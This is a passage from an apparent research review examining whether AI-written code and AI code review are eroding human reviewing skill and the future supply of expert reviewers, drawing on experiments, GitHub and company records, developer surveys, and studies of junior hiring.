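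Other label experiments have given mixed results. Rahman and colleagues describe one from 2020 in which 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when they believed a machine had written them. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) studied 447 Microsoft engineers in late 2025, nearly all of whom used AI to write code themselves. Each engineer reviewed four pieces of code, with a short message that said whether the author had used AI. The message made no detectable difference to their ratings of the code or its author. However, it presented AI as the author's tool, and reviewers might react differently to a change that an agent had written and submitted on its own.

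The author's stated job title did affect the ratings. The engineers rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it was attributed to a junior engineer rather than a very senior one. The differences were small, at 0.12 to 0.18 standard deviations, and senior reviewers were not significantly less influenced by the title than junior ones. If titles influence reviewers of every rank, AI-written code may get an easier review than it deserves when a senior engineer submits it.

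Three of the four pieces contained planted faults, eight in all, and some engineers left no comments on them, so Butler and colleagues began requiring at least one comment partway through the study. Whether an engineer commented is a poor measure of whether they detected a fault. They may notice a fault in an experiment and not bother to write it up, or they may comment on something else, such as a variable name.

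Spinellis expects faults in AI-written code to be harder to spot because the code looks so plausible. Label experiments can't test this, because they have to keep the code the same to isolate the effect of the label. The only AI-written piece of code in the Microsoft experiment had no planted faults.

Tang and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, had 28 students check and repair faulty code written by Copilot. Those who knew that an AI had written the code did better. They also seemed to search through the program more, although that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.078). Labeling code as AI-written may therefore help reviewers if it makes them suspicious, but the experiment was small and its participants were students.

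### Where reviewers look

People don't always know how carefully they have read something, so some researchers record readers' eye movements. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) had 32 practitioners from 20 organisations review four Python files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all the code before ChatGPT and Copilot existed. The researchers added faults and varied which passages were labelled as AI-written, so that some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw it without.

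An eye tracker measured how long participants' eyes rested on each passage and how far they jumped between stops. Longer jumps suggest skimming rather than line-by-line reading. Participants spent longer on passages marked as AI-written, but their eyes jumped just as far. The largest increase in time was about 60%, on a 25-line passage. Many participants said they had reviewed the marked code more thoroughly, but Khojah and colleagues conclude that they spent more time on it without reading it more closely.

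That conclusion depends on whether jump length is a good measure of thoroughness. Someone who reads a passage twice makes jumps of the same length both times, and may notice a fault on the second reading. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more faults. However, *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025) describes a comparison of 207 people in which novices looked at code for longer than experts did. A reviewer may look longer because they are careful or because they are lost. We can't tell which was true in the Swedish experiment, because the researchers did not score how many faults people found.

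Each marked passage appeared below the prompt supposedly given to the AI. Fourteen of the participants used the prompt. Seven treated it as an explanation of the code, five as a requirement to check the code against, and two as both. A reviewer who treats the prompt as a requirement can notice that the code does something sensible that nobody asked for, which is hard to see from the code alone.

### Planted faults and unstated rules

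AI reviewers are easier to test than people because researchers can repeat the same review many times. Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, planted one fault in each of several short Python functions and had AI models review each function five times.

The first five faults were textbook mistakes, such as getting the leap-year rule for century years wrong, and Claude caught all of them every time. The next five broke only the conventions of a particular profession. At first, comments in the code stated those conventions, so Claude just had to compare the code with the comments. After Zietsman made the comments neutral, Claude caught three of the faults every time and one of them four times out of five. It missed the last in all five runs. That fault was in a function that estimated interest rates by a method the bond market doesn't use. Claude passed the function each time but questioned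 whether the data was in order.

Zietsman then tried five more faults of this kind on four AI tools, two of which ran on Anthropic models:

| Fault | Claude | Codex (OpenAI) | Gemini (Google) | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft swapped | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Wrong boundary for the gas industry's day | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| External cause of injury allowed as main diagnosis | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
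| Wrong check on a ship's identification number | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Wrong electricity bill | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The detection rates of 0% and 100% come from only five runs each, on functions chosen to test the idea that AI reviewers fail when the rule is obscure. Zietsman gave the models only faulty functions, so the experiment did not measure false alarms. Small clues made a large difference. Amazon Q's score on the gas fault fell from five to two when Zietsman removed an unused line from the top of the code.

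In the fuel fault, the code swapped the correct reserves, which are 30 minutes for jets and 45 for piston aircraft. Claude's reviews stated the swapped figures as the official rule in all five runs. A pilot who had never programmed might catch this mistake if somebody pointed to the two numbers, but an excellent programmer who knew nothing about aviation probably wouldn't. Catching some of the faults that AI reviewers miss may therefore take someone who knows the field, rather than someone with the programming skill that the second step of the claim requires.

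### Plausible patches that are wrong

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) used mistakes that coding agents had already made, rather than planting faults. They took 90 patches (proposed fixes) written by agents for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the tests of a public benchmark. Using stricter tests and their own checks, the researchers judged 55 to be wrong and 35 to be correct.

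Three Claude 5.5 models then reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that affects how much work the model does before it gives a verdict. They could read the whole program and run tests of their own, but they couldn't see the stricter tests. The main results were:

| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
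|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 | 4.4 cents |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 | 9.5 cents |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 | 0.8 cents |

Even the best setting let through 45% of the wrong patches. The first author's firm makes a tool that has an AI review every change, so he had some reason to hope for a better result. For Opus, the researchers also published their hypotheses and methods in advance, which left them less room to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

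A reviewer that misses this many faults can still be worth a few cents. About one in six of the agents' Django patches that passed the benchmark's tests failed the stricter ones. At that rate, 83% of patches would be correct without any review, and review by Opus at medium effort would raise the share to 91% of accepted patches.

The true miss rate may be well below 45%, because some of the "wrong" patches may have been correct. The stricter tests came from the official fixes and sometimes checked details that the original problem report had not asked for, so a reviewer who accepted a patch that failed them was not necessarily mistaken. A Claude model judged that the report clearly required the tested behaviour for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches, and did not require it for 32. Without those 32, the experiment can no longer show that more effort helps. Shen and colleagues think a person should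 redo this classification.

Django is also public, so the model had probably seen many of the official fixes in training. Opus could reproduce about two-thirds of the new lines in those fixes from the problem reports alone. When the model appeared to draw on such memories in a review, it accepted 71% of wrong patches, compared with 46% in other reviews. Perhaps a patch looks right to the model when it resembles the remembered fix, or perhaps those patches were harder to judge. The model would have no such memories of a company's private code, so it might do better or worse there.

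For the first step of the claim, the experiment is good evidence that AI review alone lets many questionable changes through. It isn't evidence that human reviewers would do better, because none judged the same patches, and they might have accepted more than 45%.

The false alarm rates in the table are low partly because the models were instructed to reject a patch only if it failed to meet a requirement or had a functional fault that mattered. An AI reviewer that comments freely has more chances to do harm. The AI company Imbue (2026) ran a reviewer on 15 tasks that an agent had already solved. The reviewer raised issues in eight, and six of those issues were requests for more tests. Another AI system then acted on the comments and made one solution worse by changing more than the comment required. Fifteen tasks are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show why a team can't ignore false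 alarms when agents act on review comments automatically.

Older automated checks aren't reliable either, at least for security. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared two widely used scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, with human-validated judgements of 1,080 AI-written samples. Since 61% of the samples were secure, labelling every sample secure would have been correct 61% of the time. Semgrep classified 65% of the samples correctly and CodeQL 61%.

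### When author and reviewer miss the same things

A company whose AI reviewer misses 45% of faults could add a second AI reviewer with the same miss rate. If the two made mistakes independently, about 20% of faults (45% of 45%) would get past both. If they missed exactly the same faults, the second reviewer would catch nothing new. The tendency of reviewers to miss the same faults is called correlated error.

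In the Django results, Opus accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches at medium effort and 25 at high effort. If those mistakes had been independent, it would have accepted about 12 patches at both settings, but it accepted 24. Using the same model at two settings is an extreme case, and some of those 24 patches may not really have been wrong. Two people would also miss some of the same faults, because some faults are harder than others for everyone to find.

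A more serious problem arises when the author and the reviewer share a gap in their knowledge, which Zietsman argues is likely for models with similar training data. A model that has the fuel rule backwards may write the faulty function, write a test that expects the swapped figures, and then approve both, because the function, the test and the review all rest on the same mistake.

Using models from different companies helps only partly. If a team had required approval from all four tools Zietsman tested, it would have stopped four of the five faults, including the fuel rule fault, which only Gemini caught. None caught the medical coding fault. The test included no correct functions, so we can't tell how many good changes requiring all four approvals would have blocked.

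Models may be getting better at judging their own work. *Secure Coding with AI* (2025) reports that in October 2024, GPT-4o was far worse at finding security problems in code it had written than in code supplied by users. By September 2025, three models were only slightly less accurate on AI-written code. Even equal accuracy wouldn't rule out correlated error, since a model could still miss exactly the faults that come from its own misunderstandings.

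Correlated error also affects how much a human reviewer adds. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 45 of 100 faulty changes, and a person working alone would catch 40 of the 100. If the person catches 40% of the 45 that the AI missed, 27 get through, but if the person catches only faults the AI already caught, all 45 do. A person who catches fewer faults than the AI can therefore still be useful, as long as they make different mistakes. Someone who learned programming mostly from AI explanations might be more likely to miss the same faults as the AI, though this is speculation.

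To measure that contribution, researchers would have to compare people, AI, and people with AI on the same changes. None of the experiments above compares all three. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) offers a model for part of the design. In that study, 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without the help of an automated review, and the researchers measured how well they identified problems, how long they took and how confident they were. A study that also scored the automated review by itself would cover all three.

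### The missing direct test

None of these experiments compares reviewers who learned by writing code with reviewers who learned in some other way, so they don't directly test the central claim.

Researchers have done little to test the effect of even general experience, and they have mostly measured attitudes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed practitioners and found them less willing to accept AI-written changes than human-written ones without further explanation. Those with more review experience were about as reluctant as the rest, but this doesn't show whether the more experienced reviewers would have found more faults. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025) studied why beginners struggle with AI-written code and found that unfamiliar style was a recurring difficulty. Beginners might overcome that by reading a lot of AI-written code, without writing much code themselves.

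Even if experiments showed that experienced programmers catch more faults, that wouldn't prove that writing code had taught them to. Their experience includes much besides writing code, and people who were bad at the job may have left the profession.

The direct test would be a longer version of the missing experiment on beginners. Researchers would randomly assign people who can't program to one of two groups. The first would write programs by hand. The second would spend the same hours tracing, diagnosing and reviewing existing programs, with feedback on what they had missed, and would write none of their own. After a year or more, both groups would review the same changes to a large program that none of them had seen before.

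Some of the changes would be correct. The others would contain real faults that agents had made and AI reviewers had missed, since those are the faults a company needs people to find. Everyone would have plenty of time, so that haste wouldn't be mistaken for lack of skill. Half of each group would also get an AI reviewer's comments, some of them misleading. Graders who didn't know how each person had trained would count the faults found and the false alarms.

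If the third step of the claim is right, the people who wrote programs should find clearly more of the faults without raising more false alarms. With about 64 people in each group, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Showing that the two kinds of training are nearly equal would take many more people, but a company would want to know that before relying on reviewers who had never written code.

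It would be hard to find volunteers for a year of training that might leave them unable to write a program. An easier study could give review tasks to graduates of San Diego's Copilot course and of traditional courses elsewhere, though the two groups would also differ in other ways. A university could also randomly assign students to spend different shares of their practice time writing code, say a quarter or three-quarters. That would test whether people learn to review mainly by writing code, but not whether they could learn without writing any.

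## Records and surveys of code review at work

At work, reviewers and their employers decide which code to review and how long to spend on it, whereas in an experiment the researcher chooses the code and usually sets the time limit. Even an expert at work can approve a change without reading it. Evidence about what reviewers do comes from tools such as GitHub, which record who commented on each pull request and who approved it, and from developers' answers in surveys and interviews.

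### Who reviews agents' changes

Besides collecting practitioners' opinions, Agarwal and colleagues downloaded the pull request histories of 2,860 public GitHub projects that had received changes from both people and agents. In mid-2025, these projects merged more than half of the agents' changes without any human review. By February 2026, the share had fallen to about 12%. The share for changes written by people stayed at about 14%.

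This looks like a return to normal, but a change counted as reviewed if any person took part in the discussion of it, and that person could be the developer who had invoked the agent. Averaged across projects, the merged changes break down like this:

| People who took part in the review | Agent-written changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
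| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

These averages cover the whole period and weight all projects equally, regardless of size, so the shares in the first row are higher than 12% and 14%.

Agents' changes get more independent review than people's changes if the agent counts as the author, but less if the agent is only a tool and the developer who invoked it is the author. If the agent is the author, the developer's review counts as independent, and adding up the last three rows shows that someone other than the author looked at 65.5% of agents' changes, compared with 48% of people's changes. If the developer is the author, the share for agents' changes drops to 25.4%.

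Both ways of counting are defensible. A developer who asks for the online shop's download feature in two sentences hasn't written the code, and may read it with fresh eyes. But a developer who forgot to say that customers may download only their own orders is likely to forget to check it too. For faults that start in the request, it makes more sense to count the developer as an author.

The size of the improvement also depends on which average is used. In the median project, nearly all changes were reviewed in every month, whether agents or people had written them. Among projects with agent-written changes, the share that merged all of them without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. A minority of projects therefore seems to account for much of the improvement.

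Projects that skipped reviews apparently did so selectively. They merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. Leaving changes to tests unreviewed may be riskier than it sounds, since a faulty test can fail to catch later bugs.

### Whether reviewers grow laxer

A record that someone took part in a review doesn't show how closely they read the code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs that people read less closely over time. The researchers studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in popular public projects, and compared the first half of each person's reviews with the second.

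Reviewers approved the code in 30.1% of their earlier reviews and 36.8% of their later ones. The rest were not all rejections, since many reviews contain only comments. About half of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so. Comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of the reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which people stop looking closely after they have seen enough harmless changes.

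But the reviewers may have been right to relax, because all four agents in the main comparison received updates during 2025. If the agents' code improved, a reviewer who read it as closely as before would approve more of it and find less to comment on. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality.

They argue against this reading. In their view, people who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly, whereas the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. However, comments record only what reviewers reported, so they don't measure how closely reviewers read. Approving a change also usually takes fewer comments than asking for corrections, so comments would tend to fall as approvals rose even if attention stayed the same.

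Yu and colleagues also compared agents' changes with people's changes in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' changes less often than people's (31% compared with 38%), but by June they approved agents' changes about 10 percentage points more often than people's. Habituation to agents and improvements in the agents could explain this shift equally well, but reviewers simply becoming more lenient about everything could not.

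Another check was meant to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from the effect of the date. If agents were improving, the date should matter, but in the statistical models experience accounted for most of the rise in approvals. This is weak evidence, because a person's review count and the date always rise together, and the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews from which to separate the two effects.

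The median time from opening a pull request to its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. Most of that time was probably spent waiting, so the figure is weak evidence of how long anyone spent reading.

Agarwal and colleagues present Yu and colleagues' study as contradicting their own finding that human review of agents' changes became more common. Both results can be true, because people can review more of the agents' changes while reading each one less closely. The periods also barely overlap. Yu and colleagues' data end in July 2025, while the drop in unreviewed changes ran from mid-2025 to early 2026.

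### A company that doubled its output

Public projects may not be typical of commercial software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the internal records of a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests each of them merged. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

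In April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. This figure excludes developers who were active for fewer than three months. AI may not account for all of the increase. He and colleagues compared developers who had started using AI with coworkers in the same month, and their main estimate of the gain was about 1.5 times.

The company had also grown, so the total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times. The number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times, which left each reviewer with about twice as many. The share of pull requests that received each kind of review changed as follows:

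| Kind of review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| AI review | 19% | 84% |

The other human reviews were silent approvals, in which the reviewer wrote nothing. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. People commented about as much as before, but on a smaller share of the company's output. On a rough calculation, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11% of the old volume to 32% of a volume three times as large.

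Overwork and a change of policy seem to explain this better than blind trust in AI. He and colleagues compared AI-written and other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for the size of the change. The AI-written ones were no less likely to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. If reviewers had been approving AI-written code without checking it, we would expect the opposite. Late in the period, the company also began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval, so some changes went without human review as a matter of policy. Once nearly every change is AI-written, though, the few that aren't may be unusual, which would weaken the comparison.

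Some of the extra changes came from people who had done little programming recently. Managers opened about 86% more pull requests once they started using AI, the largest increase of any group. Reviewers may go too easy on these changes if managers' titles impress them as senior engineers' titles did in Butler and colleagues' experiment.

### What revert rates miss

The thinner review had no obvious effect on the quality measures available to He and colleagues. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. That share should have risen if reviewers had been letting through many more changes that immediately broke the product. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, which seems fair, but say they can't rule out slower damage.

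Suppose a bank merges the faulty `withdraw` function, and four months later an accountant notices some negative balances. By then other code depends on the function, so the team will correct it rather than revert it, and record the change as a bug fix. The online shop's leak might not lead to a bug fix at all if the only people who notice it are using it to download other customers' purchases. A team also has no reason to revert code that works, even if nobody understands it.

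Reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times, but the share of pull requests reverted fell because pull requests per developer rose about 1.8 times. AI wrote most of the company's changes only towards the end of the study, so many faults may not have surfaced by April 2026.

Bug fixes might be a better sign of trouble, and they rose 2.6-fold per developer, faster than new features did. Some may have repaired faults in AI-written code, but He and colleagues couldn't tell because they didn't have the company's list of reported faults. They checked whether developers were especially likely to open a bug fix within one or two weeks of merging an AI-written change. Developers opened more bug fixes in that time, but also more new features, so they seem to have just been busier. The check would miss a fault that took a month to appear or one that a colleague repaired.

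### Anthropic's "paradox of supervision"

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) is the source of the phrase "paradox of supervision". In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 people and analysed records of how employees used Claude. According to a reader's notes on the study, the paradox is that overseeing AI well takes deep technical skills, and relying on AI too much may erode those skills.

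That is a worry, not a measured decline, because surveys, interviews and usage records don't test anyone's skills.

The interviews do help explain the worry. OwnYourAI quotes a senior engineer who used AI mainly "in cases where I know what the answer should be", and who knew this from learning software engineering "the hard way". The engineer thought that someone earlier in their career would have to work deliberately to keep growing and not just accept what the model produced. This engineer was concerned about people who might never acquire the skills, whereas the paradox is about losing them.

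Another engineer, who normally worked on the parts of a program that users don't see, had Claude build a complex user interface. The engineer could not have built it alone and said Claude "did a way better job than I ever would've". The designers were impressed. They could judge how the interface looked and behaved, but neither they nor the engineer was well placed to check the code behind it. The senior engineer's rule of using AI where one already knows the answer would have excluded this project.

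The survey's numbers need some caution. According to the same reader's notes, employees said they used Claude in 60% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. Anthropic's questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, asked people to remember how much they had used AI twelve months before and to choose from bands 20 percentage points wide. It also began by asking for their names, and an employee of the company that makes Claude might hesitate to say, under their own name, that using it had made them a worse programmer.

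### Interviews about overloaded reviewers

Stolze and Strässle (2026), in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, interviewed five practitioners, four of whom said AI was putting more pressure on review. One estimated that reviewing an AI-written implementation took three to four times as long as generating it. Another described code that was "functionally correct, but nobody understands why", a problem known as comprehension debt. This problem already prevented a third from changing parts of a system, because he no longer knew why they were where they were.

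These practitioners had moved some of the checking out of review. They wrote down more of their rules and design decisions before the AI started, and used automated checks to enforce the rules where they could. People judged the rest, such as whether a design would be easy to maintain. Stolze and Strässle call this arrangement layered supervision.

The five interviewees no longer thought that people had to understand every line of every program. One wanted to be able to work out how a system behaved when necessary. Another said that developers might not need to understand a short-lived prototype line by line, but that they had to understand precisely every statement in a database migration, which changes how a program's data is stored. If the interviewees are right, companies may need fewer expert reviewers, but those reviewers would have to be very good. Two of the five doubted that less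 experienced developers could keep up this sort of oversight.

One interviewee supervised the AI by watching it work and interrupting as soon as it went wrong. A pull request might not show this, so a change that a developer had watched from start to finish could appear in Agarwal and colleagues' data as unreviewed.

The study includes only five interviews, so it can't show how common any of this is. The interviewees were among 50 surveyed alumni of a Swiss university's computer science programme, 23 of whom wanted help with standards for reviewing AI-written code.

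### Surveys of trust and confidence

The annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, is much larger. In the 2026 edition, over 70% of developers reported using AI daily, according to He and colleagues. The 2025 edition drew more than 49,000 developers. Only 33% trusted the accuracy of AI tools, down from 43% the year before, according to The Decoder, and 46% distrusted it, according to ADTmag (2026). The most common complaint, made by 66%, was that AI's solutions were almost right but not quite. These faults are the hardest for a reviewer, because obviously wrong code is quick to reject.

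Our World in Data (2026) points out that anyone can take Stack Overflow's survey, which the company promotes mainly through its own website, blog and email list. The sample of 49,000 is large enough to give precise percentages, but the respondents may not be typical of developers. Some of the fall in trust could also come from different people answering in different years.

In the much smaller survey that Kerner reports, LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, asked 377 people in the United States and Europe directly about reviewers' understanding. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Asked about the AI-written code they reviewed, 58% said they understood its intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how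 a change would affect the rest of the system.

CodeRabbit, the AI review company that sponsored the survey, benefits commercially from a finding that human reviewers are struggling. This is a reason to look closely at the questions, though it doesn't make the answers false. "Very confident" is a strong answer, so not all of the other 74% were saying that they failed to understand AI-written code. Grasping the intent of a change but not every detail may also have been normal before AI. Without answers to the same question from, say, 2021, nobody can tell how much of the 58% is new.

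### Where behaviour and reports agree

Records and surveys both show that reviewers have more to read. Half of LeadDev's respondents said the number of pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools, and 67% said pull requests had got bigger. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Among LeadDev's respondents, 38% said review had slowed down and 25% said it had sped up. In the public projects Agarwal and colleagues studied, the median time to merge a change also rose, from about 20 minutes to two or three hours for changes made by agents and from about five hours to eight for changes made by people.

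LeadDev's respondents most often named review capacity as the main bottleneck in delivering software. That capacity depends partly on how companies use their engineers' time. The 100 developers whom Dorner and colleagues surveyed spent a median of about three hours a week on review. If agents save developers many hours of writing code, the developers could spend some of that time on review. That would be enough to handle a doubling of code, but with an eightfold increase like Anthropic's, engineers who had spent three hours a week on review would need 24 at the same reading speed.

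### Where they clash

In the LeadDev survey, 82% of respondents said developers manually reviewed most or all AI-written code before merging it. At the company studied by He and colleagues, people reviewed 68% of pull requests and commented on 21%. The figures come from different companies, and the 82% is a share of respondents, not of changes. But an engineer at the company in the study could truthfully have given the same answer as the 82%, because approving a change without commenting still counts as manual review.

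Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* reports that most teams in a New Relic survey said they often released AI-written code without checking it line by line. This is compatible with LeadDev's 82% if many manual reviews are quick looks. New Relic sells software for monitoring programs as they run, so it too has an interest in finding that review isn't enough. The article doesn't give the number of participants.

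Attitudes and behaviour seem to conflict over trust as well. Stack Overflow found that trust in AI's accuracy had fallen by 2025, yet in the first seven months of that year the reviewers Yu and colleagues studied became more willing to approve agents' changes. Perhaps people approve code they distrust when the queue is long, or perhaps people who regularly review agents' changes trust them more than developers in general do. Yu and colleagues had data only on reviewers' actions and Stack Overflow only on opinions, so the two sources can't show whether either explanation is right.

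Records and surveys also give different impressions of code quality. Respondents to New Relic's survey rated AI-written code highly at review but reported more failures once it was in use. A study by He and colleagues found no increase in the share of reverts. Both findings could be right if teams mostly fix faults with new changes instead of reverting the old ones.

Counting the faults that reach customers would help decide between these accounts, but few companies seem to do it. Only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisation tracked such faults, while 30% said it tracked how much AI it used. A company that doesn't track faults could let its reviews get much worse before anyone noticed.

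### Why neither kind of evidence measures skill

When a reviewer approves a change after two minutes without comment, the records don't show whether they understood the code. One reviewer may have approved a version of `withdraw` because they knew that its `log` never paused, so the function was safe, while another may have approved it because they didn't know what `await` does. Fewer comments can likewise mean less skill, time or care, or better code. At He and colleagues' company, each reviewer's load doubled, which could explain the thinner reviews even if reviewers were no less skilled.

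Timing also limits what the records can show. The steepest rise in AI-written changes at that company came after November 2025, so even someone who stopped writing code entirely then had gone only about five months without practice when the records end. Most of the reviewers presumably learned to program before AI could do much of it for them, so their records can't show how people who learned with AI will review.

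Surveys have a different weakness, because people can't report faults they don't know they missed. The students Balepur and colleagues studied were fairly good at judging how well they understood code they had just produced, so self-reports are somewhat informative. But a reviewer who has never heard of race conditions could follow every line of `withdraw` and be very confident that they understood it.

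A company could get closer to measuring skill by connecting records it already has. For each serious fault that reached customers, it could look up who approved the change, how many other changes that person reviewed the same day, and how much of their own code AI had been writing. The study by He and colleagues had data on each developer's AI use and review history, but not on these faults. If heavy AI users let through more faults than equally experienced colleagues with the same workload, that would be some evidence of skill loss. The evidence would be stronger if the company had chosen at random which engineers kept writing some of their code by hand.

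## Evidence on the future supply of expert reviewers

The supply of expert reviewers grows when beginners become experts and shrinks when experts retire, move to other work or lose the skill. AI could reduce the supply if fewer beginners become experts, or if experts leave or lose the skill faster.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known figures on the inflow. It uses monthly records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees from ADP, an American payroll company, and ranks occupations by how far language models could take over their tasks. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed group therefore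 had 89 at the end and the other group had 110, which the study reports as a 19% gap. The gap was 15% a year earlier, and experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Employers opened this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs are now less likely to leave than they were in 2022. Reduced hiring is more worrying for the supply of reviewers than job losses would be, because a programmer who loses a job after three years has at least had three years of practice.

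Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap. They also compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, and adjusted for other things that might explain the difference:

| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
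| Share of workers with degrees | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points (not statistically significant) |

Adjusting for education changes the estimate most, and it is hard to know whether to do so. If something other than AI affected young graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the smaller, adjusted figure is better. But AI may be especially good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect that the researchers wanted to measure.

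The payroll sample may also exaggerate the gap. Between 2022 and 2024 it showed a difference of about 13 points between the most and least exposed occupations, while a national survey showed about 2. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, reports that the discrepancy is concentrated in education, health care and public administration. The discrepancy may therefore matter less for software. But the sample also contains few very small firms, so it could miss young programmers who joined start-ups.

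### Remote work as an alternative explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that working from home explains more of the fall in junior hiring than AI does. They analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. By 2025 the share of new hires going to juniors was 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries.

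Remote work and AI mostly affect the same office jobs, so a study that looks only at AI could attribute the effects of remote work to AI. Lambert and Schindler therefore estimated the two effects separately and then together. In the separate estimates, each additional standard deviation of exposure to AI was associated with a fall of 1.34 points in the junior share of hires, and each additional standard deviation of exposure to remote work with a fall of 1.69 points. In the joint estimate, the fall associated with remote work was still 1.42 points, but the fall associated with AI was only 0.41.

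Their explanation is that juniors are harder to supervise from a distance and learn more slowly, so hiring them is a poorer investment. One of the studies behind this explanation looked at code review. According to Allwork.Space's *Remote work may be to blame for Gen Z's entry-level hiring crisis* (2026), software engineers at a large American company received 18.3% more feedback on their code when they worked in the office, and younger engineers benefited most.

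The timing partly supports this account. The economist David Deming, quoted in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), points out that junior hiring started to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. But an early start doesn't explain why the gap in the payroll data kept growing until mid-2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found the gap in jobs that people can't do from home. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online CVs and job titles, while their own study used payroll records and workers' ages.

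Comparing occupations may be unable to settle this dispute for software, because software developers are near the top of both rankings. The two causes may also have worked together. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that remote work turned junior office tasks into work a machine could take over.

The claim that AI removes its own reviewers depends heavily on which explanation is right, and so does what a company should do. The explanation matters less for the number of people starting to learn the work, because a graduate who wasn't hired in 2024 isn't learning to review code at work, whether the reason was AI, remote work or high interest rates.

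### Why graduate unemployment is a poor guide

Other researchers doubt that AI has harmed graduates much. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, cite a 2026 study by Fairlie and Wu that found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates relative to other workers. *Class of 2026*, a series by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, reports that unemployment rose over three years among young people both with and without degrees. The institute considers AI an unlikely cause because those without degrees are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* adds that graduates' advantage over other workers had been shrinking since the 2010s.

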